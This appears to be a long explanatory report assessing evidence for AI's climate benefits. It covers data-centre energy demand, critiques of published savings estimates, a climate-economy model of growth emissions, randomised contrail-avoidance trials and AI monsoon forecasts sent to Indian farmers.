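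Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while global electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA expects their consumption to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. It put their emissions at around 180 million tonnes in the 2025 report and expects about 350 million by 2035. These figures cover all data centre work, including work unrelated to AI. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that demand could turn out higher after 2030 if companies overcome the current shortages of chips and electrical equipment.

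If data centres emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, the world would need to achieve a quarter of the agency's 1,400 million tonnes of potential savings just to offset them. That level of adoption is quite possible. But companies are already building the data centres, with five technology firms investing more than $400 billion in 2025, while most of the savings depend on decisions that factory owners, landlords and grid operators have yet to make. In the Italian energy magazine RiEnergia, the agency's analysts wrote that fears of AI supercharging climate change appear overstated, and so do hopes that AI alone will solve the problem.

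### Solar panels, meat substitutes and cars

Nicholas Stern's team, which called the use of AI "imperative", was dissatisfied with the estimates from BCG and Microsoft. Both companies sell AI, their estimates had not been peer reviewed, and they had not disclosed all their methods. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the team's own estimate for three sectors that produce nearly half of all emissions.

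| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (GtCO2e) | Saving from AI in 2035 (GtCO2e a year) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | 1.8 | AI raises the output of solar panels and wind turbines by up to 20% |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | 0.9 to 3.0 | AI makes substitutes tastier and, in the higher scenario, as cheap as animal products |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | AI helps people share vehicles and makes electric ones cheaper |
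| Total | 27.2 | 3.2 to 5.4 | |

To estimate how fast people would take up cleaner products, Stern and colleagues used adoption curves. A successful new product usually spreads slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills up, so a graph of its market share looks like a stretched letter S. They drew a curve for each sector from the history of similar technologies. A product's position on the curve depends on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is. They rated each of these on a five-colour scale from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2), gave each a weight, and added up the results:

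maturity score = weight × affordability + weight × attractiveness + weight × accessibility

The team rated the products of 2035 twice, once for business as usual (the projected path without the extra use of AI) and once for a world that uses AI to improve them. Each score corresponds to a market share, and the team counted the difference between the two shares as the effect of AI.

In an example with invented figures, a plant-based cheese is scored with weights of 0.5 for affordability, 0.3 for attractiveness (here, taste) and 0.2 for accessibility. Without AI, it rates 0 for affordability, −1 for taste and +1 for accessibility, which gives a score of −0.1 and a market share of 10%. If AI improves the taste rating to +1, the score rises to 0.5 and the share to 30%. If the raters expect AI to improve taste only to 0, the score is 0.2 and the share 18%. Lowering that one rating by one colour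 therefore cuts AI's effect on market share by more than half, from 20 percentage points to 8.

The shape of the curve is based on history, but the ratings for 2035 are judgements. For meat and dairy, Stern and colleagues "assume that AI improves attractiveness" by finding proteins with a better taste and texture. On that assumption, substitutes take 18 to 33% of the market in 2035, compared with 8 to 14% under business as usual. In the "highly ambitious" scenario, AI also makes substitutes as cheap as animal products in every category, and their share reaches 27 to 50%.

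The top of the total range, 5.4 GtCO2e, comes from this second scenario, with meat and dairy accounting for 3.0 GtCO2e, or 56%. The highest figure therefore depends on the world replacing up to half of its meat and dairy by 2035, mostly because AI has solved problems of taste and cost. If AI only improves the taste, the total falls to between 3.2 and 4.0 GtCO2e.

The estimate also seems to assume that nearly every substitute replaces an animal product. Raising the share from 14% to 50% adds 36 percentage points, and 36% of the sector's 8.7 GtCO2e is 3.1 GtCO2e, almost exactly the reported saving. But if some people stopped buying beef, its price would probably fall and others would buy more. The estimate attributes all of the improvement beyond business as usual to AI, but food companies could also improve the taste and price of substitutes without AI, and governments could subsidise them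 or tax beef.

### The 20% for wind and solar power

The 1.8 GtCO2e estimate for the power sector depends on the assumption that AI could raise the output of wind and solar installations by up to 20%. Stern and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) for this assumption. In their reference list, they describe it only as a paper on wind power efficiency from AI.

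An NREL study published the following year fits this description, though it may not be the one they meant. *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Wind Plant Optimization for Nationwide Evaluation of Land Use* (2024) examined wake steering, in which operators turn a turbine slightly so that its turbulent wake misses the turbines behind it. *NREL's Artificial Intelligence Work Reveals Benefits to Wind Industry* (Hicks, 2024) explains that the researchers trained a neural network on simulations of more than 250,000 wind farm layouts. The study reports that wind farms designed around wake steering would need 18% less land on average, not that they would generate 18% more electricity.

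The gain in electricity is much smaller. The US Department of Energy's *Wake Steering Performance Evaluated at Scale* (2019) describes trials at a commercial wind farm that matched simulations, which suggest a gain of 1 to 2% a year.

Another figure of 20% comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its system forecast the output of Google's wind farms 36 hours ahead, so that the farms could promise the grid a set amount of power for each hour of the next day. *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy* says that this raised the value of the power by roughly 20%, compared with making no such promises. Buyers pay more for power they can plan around, but the turbines did not generate 20% more of it. Stern and colleagues correctly cite this result elsewhere in their paper as an increase in economic value.

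Better forecasts can also increase the electricity wind and solar farms supply, because grid operators sometimes switch the farms off when they can't use the power. But for this alone to yield 20% more electricity, grids would have to be wasting a sixth of what the farms could produce. Most waste much less, although the share tends to grow as a country builds more wind and solar farms.

If the true gain were 2% and the saving shrank in proportion, the power sector would save about 0.2 GtCO2e instead of 1.8. The total for the three sectors would then be 1.6 to 3.8 GtCO2e. The 2% figure is also uncertain for 2035, but field trials at least support it.

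Even if every figure in the study is correct, AI would take the three sectors only 36% of the way from business as usual to an ambitious path for 2035. Business as usual here assumes that governments keep the pledges they have announced. The remaining 64% would have to come from other measures, or from uses of AI that the study leaves out, such as helping governments design better policies.

Stern and colleagues call AI "imperative" because they expect it to cut emissions by more than the 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e that data centres might emit. That would be a good reason to use AI, but it doesn't make AI necessary, because other measures could cut emissions just as much. Their estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Systemiq, a consultancy where six of the eight authors work, holds the underlying data, which are not openly available.

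### Savings that lead to more consumption

Stern and colleagues also leave out the rebound effect that Rehak warned about. The IEA warns that rebound effects could cancel out the savings it describes, but does not estimate their size.

Suppose a courier firm uses AI to plan its routes and burns 10% less fuel per parcel. It lowers its prices, and customers send 4% more parcels. The firm now burns 93.6% (0.90 × 1.04) of the fuel it used before, a saving of 6.4% instead of the expected 10%. The rebound has cancelled 36% of the expected saving. If customers sent 12% more parcels, the firm would burn slightly more fuel than before.

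Stern and colleagues expect two-thirds or more of the emissions saving from light vehicles to come from AI that helps people share them, which would reduce the kilometres driven. The IEA points out that self-driving cars could also draw passengers away from public transport, which would increase driving. Both could happen, and the net effect may depend more on fares and road charges than on the quality of the AI.

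Data centres have become far more efficient, but they are not using less power. According to the IEA, the energy needed for each AI task is falling at a rate "unprecedented in energy history". Total consumption is still set to double by 2030 because more people are using AI, and for more demanding tasks. Only part of this growth is a rebound effect, since some of the new uses would have emerged without the efficiency gains.

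Researchers have paid little attention to AI's wider environmental consequences, such as rebound. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, of which 523 dealt with the environment. Of those 523, 82% presented AI's effects as positive, but only 11% looked at wider consequences. The positive share was 92% among studies of particular applications and 53% among those that considered wider consequences.

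Carmeno and colleagues suggest that the choice of topics explains part of this difference, because engineers tend to study tools designed to help the environment. The count of optimistic papers suggests that adding up the results of application studies will give too high a total, though it doesn't measure how much AI helps.

### An audit of 154 claims

In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), Ketan Joshi, an analyst who has worked with renewable energy companies, examined the evidence that supporters of AI give for its climate benefits. He collected 154 prominent claims from technology companies such as Google and Microsoft and from institutions such as the IEA, then classified each by the type of AI it referred to and the type of evidence it cited.

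He found that 26% of the claims cited published academic research and 36% cited nothing. The rest relied on weaker sources, such as company websites. Most claims were about what he calls "traditional" AI, meaning older, smaller systems for narrow tasks. He found no case in which a consumer product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

The audit is a campaign document as well as research. Joshi, in *NEW REPORT*, thanks six organisations for their support, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth, Friends of the Earth U.S. and Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD). CAAD's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* called 74% of the claims "unproven", which is more than the audit can show. That figure includes every claim that did not cite an academic paper, even if a company had measured the saving properly and published it on its own website.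 An academic citation doesn't guarantee that a claim is sound either, as the 20% figure for wind and solar power shows. Controlled trials would be better evidence than any citation, and a few exist, including one that tested AI forecasts for avoiding aircraft contrails.

Joshi also argues that even if the benefits of traditional AI are real, the growth in energy use from generative AI "dwarfs" them. On the IEA's figures, however, if companies cut emissions by the full 1,400 million tonnes, the saving would be four times what data centres are likely to emit in 2035. Joshi would be right only if adoption stayed very low, which the IEA considers possible.

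Joshi's finding about types of AI is more useful. The IEA's total, like BCG's, rests on applications that already existed, and most of the claims Joshi collected concern narrow models, so none of this is evidence that the world needs stronger systems. The absence of proven savings from chatbots is only weak evidence against stronger systems, because a search for consumer products that cut emissions would probably miss the savings from an engineer using a general-purpose model to write software for a power grid.

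### When growth outweighs the savings

None of the estimates so far includes what might be AI's largest effect on emissions. If AI makes the world much richer, people will build, travel and consume more. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, tried to include this effect by adding AI to DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy. In DICE, economic activity causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. Their version calculates emissions roughly as follows:

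emissions = (1 − share avoided by AI applications) × (ordinary capital × its carbon intensity + AI capital × its carbon intensity) × (1 − share avoided by climate policy)

Ordinary capital means buildings, vehicles and machines, and AI capital means data centres and the equipment inside them. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of capital. AI applications reduce emissions everywhere, but AI also adds data centres and speeds up growth, which adds ordinary capital.

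Ye and colleagues considered two futures. In one, AI has a modest effect on growth, as earlier computing and communications technologies did. In the other, it sets off a new industrial revolution.

| | No AI | Modest AI | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in income per person by 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 under weak policy (GtCO2) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
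| Warming added by AI by 2100 under weak policy | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Cut in carbon intensity needed to break even | – | 28% | 90% |
| Share of AI's economic gain lost to climate costs: weak policy | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| The same: best carbon price | – | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| The same: warming limited to 2°C | – | 10.6% | 3.0% |

Their result includes the savings from AI applications, which they set in the model at 3 Gt in 2035, midway between the estimates of the IEA and Stern's team. By their figures, the applications save about 8 Gt a year by 2100 in the modest case, but growth adds 12.8 Gt and computing 9.9 Gt. In the industrial revolution case, the applications save about 12 Gt, while growth adds 21.2 Gt and computing 40.4 Gt.

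The break-even figures are the cuts in the whole economy's carbon intensity that AI applications would have to achieve to cancel out AI's own emissions. If an economy doubles, emissions per dollar of output must halve to keep total emissions steady. Ye and colleagues compare a 28% cut to the world moving from Cambodia's carbon intensity to Greece's by 2050, and a 90% cut to moving from Pakistan's to Sweden's. Sweden, which has effective carbon taxes, took 4 years to achieve a decline comparable to the first and 26 years to achieve one comparable to the second. The calculation also assumes that AI delivers these cuts free of charge.

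### What a carbon price changes

The results depend heavily on climate policy. In the model, "weak policy" means an average global carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising by 2.5% a year to only about $43 in 2100. With modest AI, the price that maximises welfare over time would be $105 in 2050 and $291 in 2100. The 2100 price would be $356 without AI and $557 with an AI-driven industrial revolution.

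At the best carbon price, the world keeps nearly all of the economic benefit of AI. The best rate of AI investment also rises, because a cooler climate does less damage to future income. In the industrial revolution scenario, that rate in 2100 is 5.1% of output under weak policy and 12.7% if governments hold warming to 2°C. AI makes warming worse under weak policy, but at least three-quarters of its economic gain remains. These results support a carbon price rather than the case against AI that the paper's title suggests.

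Several of the model's assumptions may make AI look worse for the climate than it will turn out to be. The model projects 4.2°C of warming in 2100 with an AI-driven industrial revolution, which implies about 3.4°C without AI. UNEP expects 2.8°C under current policies. If the world is already on a cleaner path than the model assumes, each dollar of extra growth will add less carbon dioxide than the model projects.

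The figure for computing, an extra 40.4 Gt in 2100, is also very high. It is more than all the carbon dioxide the world now emits by burning fuel, and over a hundred times what the IEA expects from data centres in 2035. Ye and colleagues start from an estimate that AI emitted 220 million tonnes around 2020, though published figures for data centres range from 38 to 330 million. They assume that emissions per dollar of AI capital will fall, but investment grows much faster. The result would hold only if a large part of the AI industry still depended on fossil fuels at the end of the century.

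The model's most doubtful assumption is about clean energy. In the industrial revolution scenario, AI more than doubles economic growth but doesn't lower the cost of the measures that climate policy pays for, such as replacing a coal plant. The savings from AI applications grow, but the team based them on estimates for existing tools. An AI that could transform the whole economy would probably make some clean technologies cheaper too, as Huang and Hassabis hope. No one knows how much cheaper, so the model doesn't rule out that such gains would outweigh the emissions from growth.

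Some readers may also object to blaming AI for emissions that come from higher incomes, since the same reasoning would count against schools and vaccines. The objection is fair if the question is whether AI is good for people, and Ye and colleagues count the extra income as a benefit. But it is weaker if the question is whether AI will solve climate change, because the same emissions cause the same warming whatever activity produced them.

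In the model, a high enough carbon price can also hold warming to 2°C without any AI. This does not prove that AI is unnecessary, because DICE assumes that a technology to eliminate the last emissions will be available at a known price. AI adds most to warming in this model when governments do little, which is relevant to Schmidt's bet that AI would do better than badly organised governments.

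## A trial of AI forecasts to prevent aircraft contrails

Researchers have tested few of AI's promised climate savings in randomised trials. One exception is avoiding contrails, the white trails that aircraft leave behind. In early 2025 American Airlines, Google, the flight-planning company Flightkeys and the research group Contrails.org tried to steer flights to Europe around air where contrails would last. Flights that followed a contrail-avoiding plan formed 62% less contrail than ordinary flights. Across all the flights that could have had such a plan, the reduction was only 11.6%, because dispatchers and pilots seldom used one.

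### How contrails warm the planet

Jet engines emit water vapour and soot. DLR's *Changing flight altitudes avoids the formation of climate-damaging contrails* (2023) explains that in very cold air, droplets form on the soot and immediately freeze into ice crystals. The crystals soon disappear in dry air, but if the relative humidity measured against ice is above 100%, a condition called *ice supersaturation*, they last and the trail can spread into a sheet of thin cloud. According to The Week's *Operation Blue Skies*, this happens along a little more than 5% of the distance aircraft fly.

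A contrail cloud traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. By day it also reflects sunlight, so it may have almost no net effect or even cool the planet, but at night it only warms. Most of the warming therefore comes from the small share of flights that cross supersaturated air in the evening or at night. That air often lies in shallow patches, and an aircraft can avoid one by climbing or descending 2,000 feet (about 600 metres).

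Contrails cause 1 to 2% of global warming, according to a Contrails.org figure quoted in McDermott's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change* (2026). The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* attributes about a third of aviation's climate impact to them, and other researchers think they may warm the planet as much as all the carbon dioxide aircraft have ever emitted. The British aviation minister told Parliament in April 2026 that "significant scientific uncertainties remain" (Parallel Parliament, *Aviation*, 2026). Avoiding every contrail would leave at least 98% of warming untouched, but it would work fast, because contrails disappear within hours while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

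### Inside the flight-planning software

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. It ran for 17 weeks, from January to May 2025, on 28 routes from the United States to Europe, which aircraft mostly fly at night. Every two or three weeks, the team randomly assigned each route to a treatment or control group.

Google's forecast came from a machine-learning model trained on images from a weather satellite. The model learned which conditions produce contrails that the satellite can see. It then used an ordinary weather forecast to estimate the probability that an aircraft would form such a contrail at a given place and height. The team multiplied this probability by the average warming from contrails at that hour, latitude and season, and expressed the result in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

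Flightkeys' software normally looks for the cheapest plan, counting fuel, delays and the fees countries charge for crossing their airspace. For the trial it added a price for contrails:

cost of a plan = fuel and other costs + $50 × forecast contrail warming in tonnes

Suppose the usual route costs $30,000 and its contrails would warm the planet as much as 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a lower-altitude route costs $30,400 and its contrails would cause the equivalent of 5 tonnes. With contrails priced at $50 a tonne, the totals are $32,000 and $30,650, and the software picks the lower route. At $10 a tonne, the totals are $30,400 and $30,450, and it keeps the usual one.

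The team dropped flights with a forecast below 10 tonnes, which left 1,232 in the treatment group and 1,172 in the control group. For treatment flights, the dispatcher (who plans the flight and shares responsibility for it with the pilots) saw a coloured border on the screen and an optional contrail-avoiding plan beside the ordinary ones. Control flights went ahead as normal, and their crews and dispatchers had no sign that they were part of a trial.

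A second program then searched satellite images for contrails and matched them to flights, allowing for the wind. The team ran it only after the trial had ended and after deciding which groups to compare. These precautions matter because many of the authors work for Google, Flightkeys or American Airlines.

| Flights compared with the control group | Number | Less contrail per km flown (95% range) | Estimated cut in contrail warming | Fuel use |
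|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible flights in the treatment group | 1,232 | 11.6% (2.1 to 20.3%) | 13.7% | 0.55% lower |
| Dispatcher released the avoiding plan | 190 | 29.5% (9.7 to 46.0%) | 35.5% | 0.30% higher |
| Aircraft also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% (47.1 to 75.3%) | 69.3% | 0.02% higher |

### Why the two results differ

The 11.6% is an *intention-to-treat* result, which compares every flight assigned to treatment with every flight assigned to control, whether or not anyone acted on the assignment. The 62% is a *per-protocol* result, which counts only flights that followed the trial's instructions. Dispatchers released the contrail-avoiding plan for 15.4% of eligible flights, and only 7.8% flew it as planned.

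Per-protocol results can mislead because people choose whether to comply. Suppose half of all flights meet storms and form contrails along 10% of their route, while the other half have calm weather and form them along 4%. If dispatchers use the new plans only in calm weather, flights that follow the plans will average 4%, compared with 7% for all flights, even if the plans are useless. Something similar could have happened in the trial, since dispatchers said they used the plans less when they were busy, and bad weather keeps them busy.

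Sankar and colleagues therefore also compared each avoiding flight with the ordinary plan the software had drawn up for it. By this measure, forecast contrail was 49% lower for flights that followed the avoidance plan and 25% lower for all flights whose dispatchers released it. These reductions are smaller than the observed ones but still substantial, so selection probably explains only part of the effect.

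The team's definition of flying "as planned" may also have inflated the 62%. A flight qualified if its forecast contrail warming was close to the planned amount, so flights that strayed into contrail-prone air tended not to qualify. The published totals imply that the 78 flights that did not qualify averaged about 277 km of contrail each, more than the control flights' average of 255 km.

The 11.6% may also be too high. If 15.4% of flights formed 29.5% less contrail and the rest matched the control group, the overall reduction would be about 4.5%. The treatment flights that used ordinary plans must therefore also have formed less contrail than the control group, averaging about 239 km each based on the totals. Those flights were not rerouted to avoid contrails, so the most likely explanations are chance and differences in route or weather. The team's 95% range includes 4.5%, which may be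 closer to what avoidance achieved at this level of use.

### Aircraft types, fuel and unseen contrails

Randomly assigning 28 routes every few weeks balances the groups much less reliably than randomly assigning each flight. Boeing 777s made 74% of the control flights but only 50% of the treatment flights, with 787s making the rest. Sankar and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each aircraft type separately and then giving the types the same weight in both groups. The correction left the 11.6% unchanged but lowered the figure for released plans from 36.4% to 29.5%.

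The analysis could not correct for weather. Flights on the same route in the same fortnight often meet similar conditions, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent flights. But the statistical test treated each flight as independent, so the ranges in the table are probably too narrow.

Before the correction, the treatment group seemed to burn 7.2% less fuel, mostly because it had fewer 777s. The remaining 0.55% difference was barely statistically significant, and the team attributes it to leftover differences between the groups, since avoiding contrails should not save fuel. The team found no significant difference in fuel use for the flights that used the contrail-avoiding plans. The detours may still have used extra fuel, because earlier studies predict an increase of 0.1 to 0.2% across an airline's flights, which the trial was unable to detect. The University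 of Cambridge's *Changing flight paths could slash aviation’s climate impact, study suggests* reports that the warming avoided would more than make up for the extra carbon dioxide.

The satellite measured where contrails formed but not how much they warmed the planet, so the warming column in the table multiplies the observed contrails by modelled averages. The satellite also misses many contrails. One study found that it shows only 42% of the contrail length visible in sharper images, although a simulation suggests that, under clear skies, the contrails it detects at some point in their lives account for 97% of the heat that contrails trap. Because the forecasting model was trained on data from the same satellite, it may not help flights avoid contrails the satellite cannot detect. The team limited both avoidance and measurement to the part of each flight west of 30°W, roughly the middle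 of the Atlantic, so the percentages do not apply to whole journeys.

### The Maastricht trial

Air traffic controllers had already shown that aircraft could avoid contrails without machine-learning forecasts. In 2021 the centre in Maastricht that handles high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and north-west Germany ran a trial with DLR, the German aerospace centre. *Can we successfully avoid persistent contrails by small altitude adjustments of flights* (Sausen, Hofer and colleagues, 2023) calls it the first operational trial of its kind.

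In *Operational Live-Trial for Contrail Prevention at the Maastricht Upper Area Control*, Ehrmanntraut, Sitova and colleagues forecast contrails by applying two physics tests to temperature and humidity from the German weather service's ordinary computer model. The tests checked whether exhaust would form a contrail and whether the air was supersaturated with respect to ice, so that the contrail would last. Staff used the resulting maps to decide which altitudes to block in the evening, and controllers told pilots to climb or descend by up to 2,000 feet. They did this only every other day.

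Over nine months, controllers moved 212 aircraft. Each case in the trial was one section of airspace at one hour. On days when controllers did not intervene, lasting contrails appeared in 44.9% of the 985 cases where the forecast predicted them. On days when controllers intervened, lasting contrails appeared in 21.7% of such cases, about half as often. But the second figure comes from only 23 cases, five of which had contrails. Ehrmanntraut and colleagues had to exclude many others, for example because controllers could not move every aircraft or the damp layer was too thick. The result is therefore more comparable to the American trial's 62% than to its 11.6%.

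So contrails can be avoided without AI, but AI may still be needed in practice to do this across a whole industry. On days when no action was taken in Maastricht, more than half of the predicted contrails never appeared, and each false alarm could send an aircraft on a needless detour. Staff also had to plan the changes and sort the satellite results by hand. Machine learning could improve the forecasts, and it let the American team check more than 2,400 flights automatically.

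An earlier small trial, reported by Sanekommu, Engberg and colleagues (2024) in *Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation*, used both a physics simulation and a machine-learning model. Neither that trial nor the later one compared the two methods on the same flights, so it remains unclear how much AI improves the forecasts. Weather services could also improve their humidity forecasts, because their models were not designed to predict humidity accurately enough for contrail avoidance.

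The AI that forecast the contrails was narrow. The only general-purpose model that Sankar and colleagues mention is Google's Gemini, which helped to draft their paper. Yet Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), an essay by the investor Andrew Beebe, weighs the trial against the carbon emissions of the data centres that technology companies are building. Just four of these companies are expected to spend $745 billion on them in 2026. The trial is good evidence for funding contrail forecasts, but not for building general-purpose models.

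### Why most flights ignored the forecast

Low uptake limited the contrail reduction in the American trial more than forecast quality did. With a perfect forecast, the 7.8% of flights that followed it would have formed no contrails, which would have cut the total by only about 8%. If every flight had followed the existing forecast, the reduction might have been around 50%, though probably less, because some of the flights that didn't follow it had few good alternative routes.

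Dispatchers and crews disliked contrail-avoiding plans that had the aircraft descend and climb again in mid-flight. The airline prefers the organised tracks that most North Atlantic traffic uses, but for technical reasons the software's tools for joining those tracks did not work with the avoiding plans. The screen showed contrail zones only from above, which made it hard to see why a plan changed altitude. Some dispatchers rejected plans because of turbulence. Others were busy, and dispatchers varied widely in how often they took part. Doubt about the forecast was not among the common reasons they gave. About half of the released plans then went wrong in the air. Sankar and colleagues suggest showing the forecast to pilots and automating more of the planning, neither of which requires a more capable AI model.

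Airlines also have little reason to take part. The price of $50 a tonne for contrails existed only in the software, so American Airlines never paid it, but the airline would have had to pay for any extra fuel. An Associated Press report in The Republic names the cost of extra fuel as one of the biggest deterrents. According to R&D World, American has not made contrail avoidance part of its regular planning, and a campaigner who raised the idea with other large airlines met "a little bit of pushback".

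### Incentives and orders from the ground

On 17 July 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's carbon market that would create such an incentive. Airlines that avoid warming contrails would receive free emission allowances, according to Transport & Environment's *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*. Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and member states can still amend the proposal, and countries would apply it only from January 2029. The market would still mainly cover flights within Europe and would later add some to nearby countries, so flights like those in the American trial would apparently earn no allowances.

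Stone's *Excluding long-haul flights from EU emissions scheme* reports a campaign group's estimate that the EU would miss 67% of the climate impact of contrails if it left long flights out of its monitoring. The monitoring system is due to expand from flights within Europe to all EU-related flights in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU aviation tracker tackles contrails and gaps in climate reporting*. But monitoring alone does not mean that anyone is paid to avoid contrails.

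Cathay Pacific got more of its crews to take part by sending the forecasts straight to the flight deck. Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* reports that more than 80 of about 100 targeted flights followed avoidance routes. Galen (2026), in *Cathay Pacific and Google Test AI Contrail Avoidance*, puts the reduction in contrail warming on participating flights at roughly 40%. This is another per-protocol figure, from a small trial on selected flights.

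Britain is instead returning to the Maastricht approach, with AI forecasts added. In August 2026 it launched Operation Blue Skies, a £5 million trial in which controllers will tell some aircraft over the eastern North Atlantic to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. The trial will cover 20 to 40 days in each of the next two winters. About 10,000 flights should pass through the area on those days, and Google's technical lead told McDermott that moving 1 to 5% of them would show a measurable effect. Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge will check the results independently. Controllers will avoid the busiest periods, so the trial may not show whether they could also move aircraft when the airspace is crowded.

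## AI monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers have much more to gain from a good forecast than airline dispatchers had from contrail forecasts, which they mostly ignored. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers to say when the monsoon rains would probably start in their area. The predictions came partly from two AI weather models. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that helped write the messages, calls the programme the largest of its kind in the world.

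### Why the first rains matter

Much of Indian farming depends on a rainy season of about four months. Farmers have to decide how much land to plant, and with what, before they know when the rains will begin. An early start means a long season, in which cash crops such as cotton do well. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimated from district harvests between 1997 and 2022 that a three-week delay in the rains lowers rice yields by 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%, even if the season brings the same amount of rain.

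In a false start to the monsoon, a few wet days lead farmers to sow, and then a dry spell kills the seedlings. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) warn in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that farmers who plant too early can lose the whole crop. For the 2025 forecasts, the start of the monsoon was therefore defined as the first typical five-day wet spell with no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days.

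The more a farmer could lose by sowing, the surer they need to be that the rains will continue. Suppose sowing now earns $200 if the rains continue and loses $100 if they stop, while waiting earns a safe $120. On average, sowing now pays more than waiting only if the chance of continued rain is above 73%. For a neighbour whose well would limit the loss to $20, the threshold is 64%. If the chance is 70%, the first farmer should wait and the neighbour should sow. For this reason, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that forecasters should send farmers probabilities rather than a single date or an instruction.

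Few farmers had access to similar forecasts before. The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date correlates little with when the rains start elsewhere.

### Two weather models and 124 years of rainfall

Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for atmospheric physics. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), built by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, was trained instead on records of the world's weather since 1979. It predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its present state, then uses each prediction to make the next until it reaches the date the forecaster wants. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that calculates large movements of air from physics and uses a neural network for processes too small for its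 grid.

Developers trained both models to predict global weather over short periods, not the start of the monsoon, and neither can predict rainfall far enough ahead to rule out a false start. A forecaster needs to know about rain 45 days away to say that the monsoon will begin in 15 days. A team led from the University of Chicago addressed this problem using 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records. Their statistical formula gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when the rains usually last, and less when a dry spell often follows. It calculates the probability that the monsoon will start in each of the next four weeks, or later.

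These models need little computing power. Outlook Business reports that AI weather models can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based system needs thousands of hours of processor time. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth says AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy, and quotes a researcher on the team as saying such models can run on desktop computers. Training takes more computing power, but far less than training a frontier language model. Google DeepMind reported training GraphCast, another weather model the team tested, on 32 of Google's AI chips in about four weeks. Meta used more than 16,000 processors to train the largest version of its 2024 language model Llama 3.1, and developers have since built much larger clusters. The Indian forecasts are therefore evidence only for narrow AI models.

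### Beating the calendar

Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and the European centre's physics-based model, the IFS, on past monsoons. They used forecasts from two dates a week, beginning in early May, as a weather service would have to. Researchers often start a model only a few days before a known event, which hides false alarms. The team measured how many days off each predicted start was, how often a model predicted a start that didn't come, and how often it missed a real one. The monsoon starts only once a year and the AI models had trained on most years since 1979, leaving few unseen years for testing, so the team also ran most of them on 1965 to 1978.

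Up to 15 days ahead, most models predicted the start of the monsoon about two days more accurately than the historical average did. At 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than the average, although a few gave useful probabilities up to about three weeks ahead.

The physics-based model did about as well as the best AI models. Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure, and they considered the sample too small for a firm ranking. The university institute was less cautious when it announced the programme, claiming that NeuralGCM and AIFS "consistently outperformed" both the other AI models and the conventional one. Practical limits also affected the choice of models. GenCast, another Google model, did well but needed roughly 100 times as much computing as the other AI models, so the team could not test it on enough past seasons.

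On this evidence, AI was not strictly necessary for an accurate forecast. Its main advantage was lower cost. A small team could rerun decades of past monsoons on the same model version it would use for live forecasts, then combine several models. A poor country's weather service could do the same without a supercomputer.

### Beating an informed farmer

A model looks more useful than it is when compared with the historical average. Suppose that over 20 past years the monsoon reached a district before 26 June in 15 of them, in the week starting 26 June in two, and later in three. The historical average gives that week a 10% chance (2 in 20). But a farmer who is still waiting for the monsoon on 26 June can rule out the 15 early years, and would put the chance at 40% (2 in 5). In a real example from Aitken and colleagues, the two figures were 9% and 42%.

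They therefore built a simple statistical model of what such a farmer would expect, and argued that nobody should send out a forecast that cannot beat it. Some farmers take official forecasts at face value, so a forecast less accurate than their own judgement would leave them worse off.

To compare the two, they used measures that include the Brier score, which is based on the gap between the forecast probability and what happened:

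score for one week = (outcome − forecast probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the monsoon starts in that week and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the rains come in the week after 26 June, the calendar's 9% forecast scores 0.83 and the farmer's 42% forecast scores 0.34. The farmer's score is better only because the farmer has noticed that it hasn't rained yet.

More than a week ahead, the AI models failed this test on their own, but the blend of both models and the rainfall records passed. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score for 2000 to 2024 was about 25% better than the calendar's and about 15% better than the informed farmer's. Its lead shrank at longer range but lasted four weeks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the AI models were trained on many of the same years. For the 1965 to 1978 seasons, the gain was smaller and lasted only three weeks, though the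 weather data from those years, before satellites, are also poorer.

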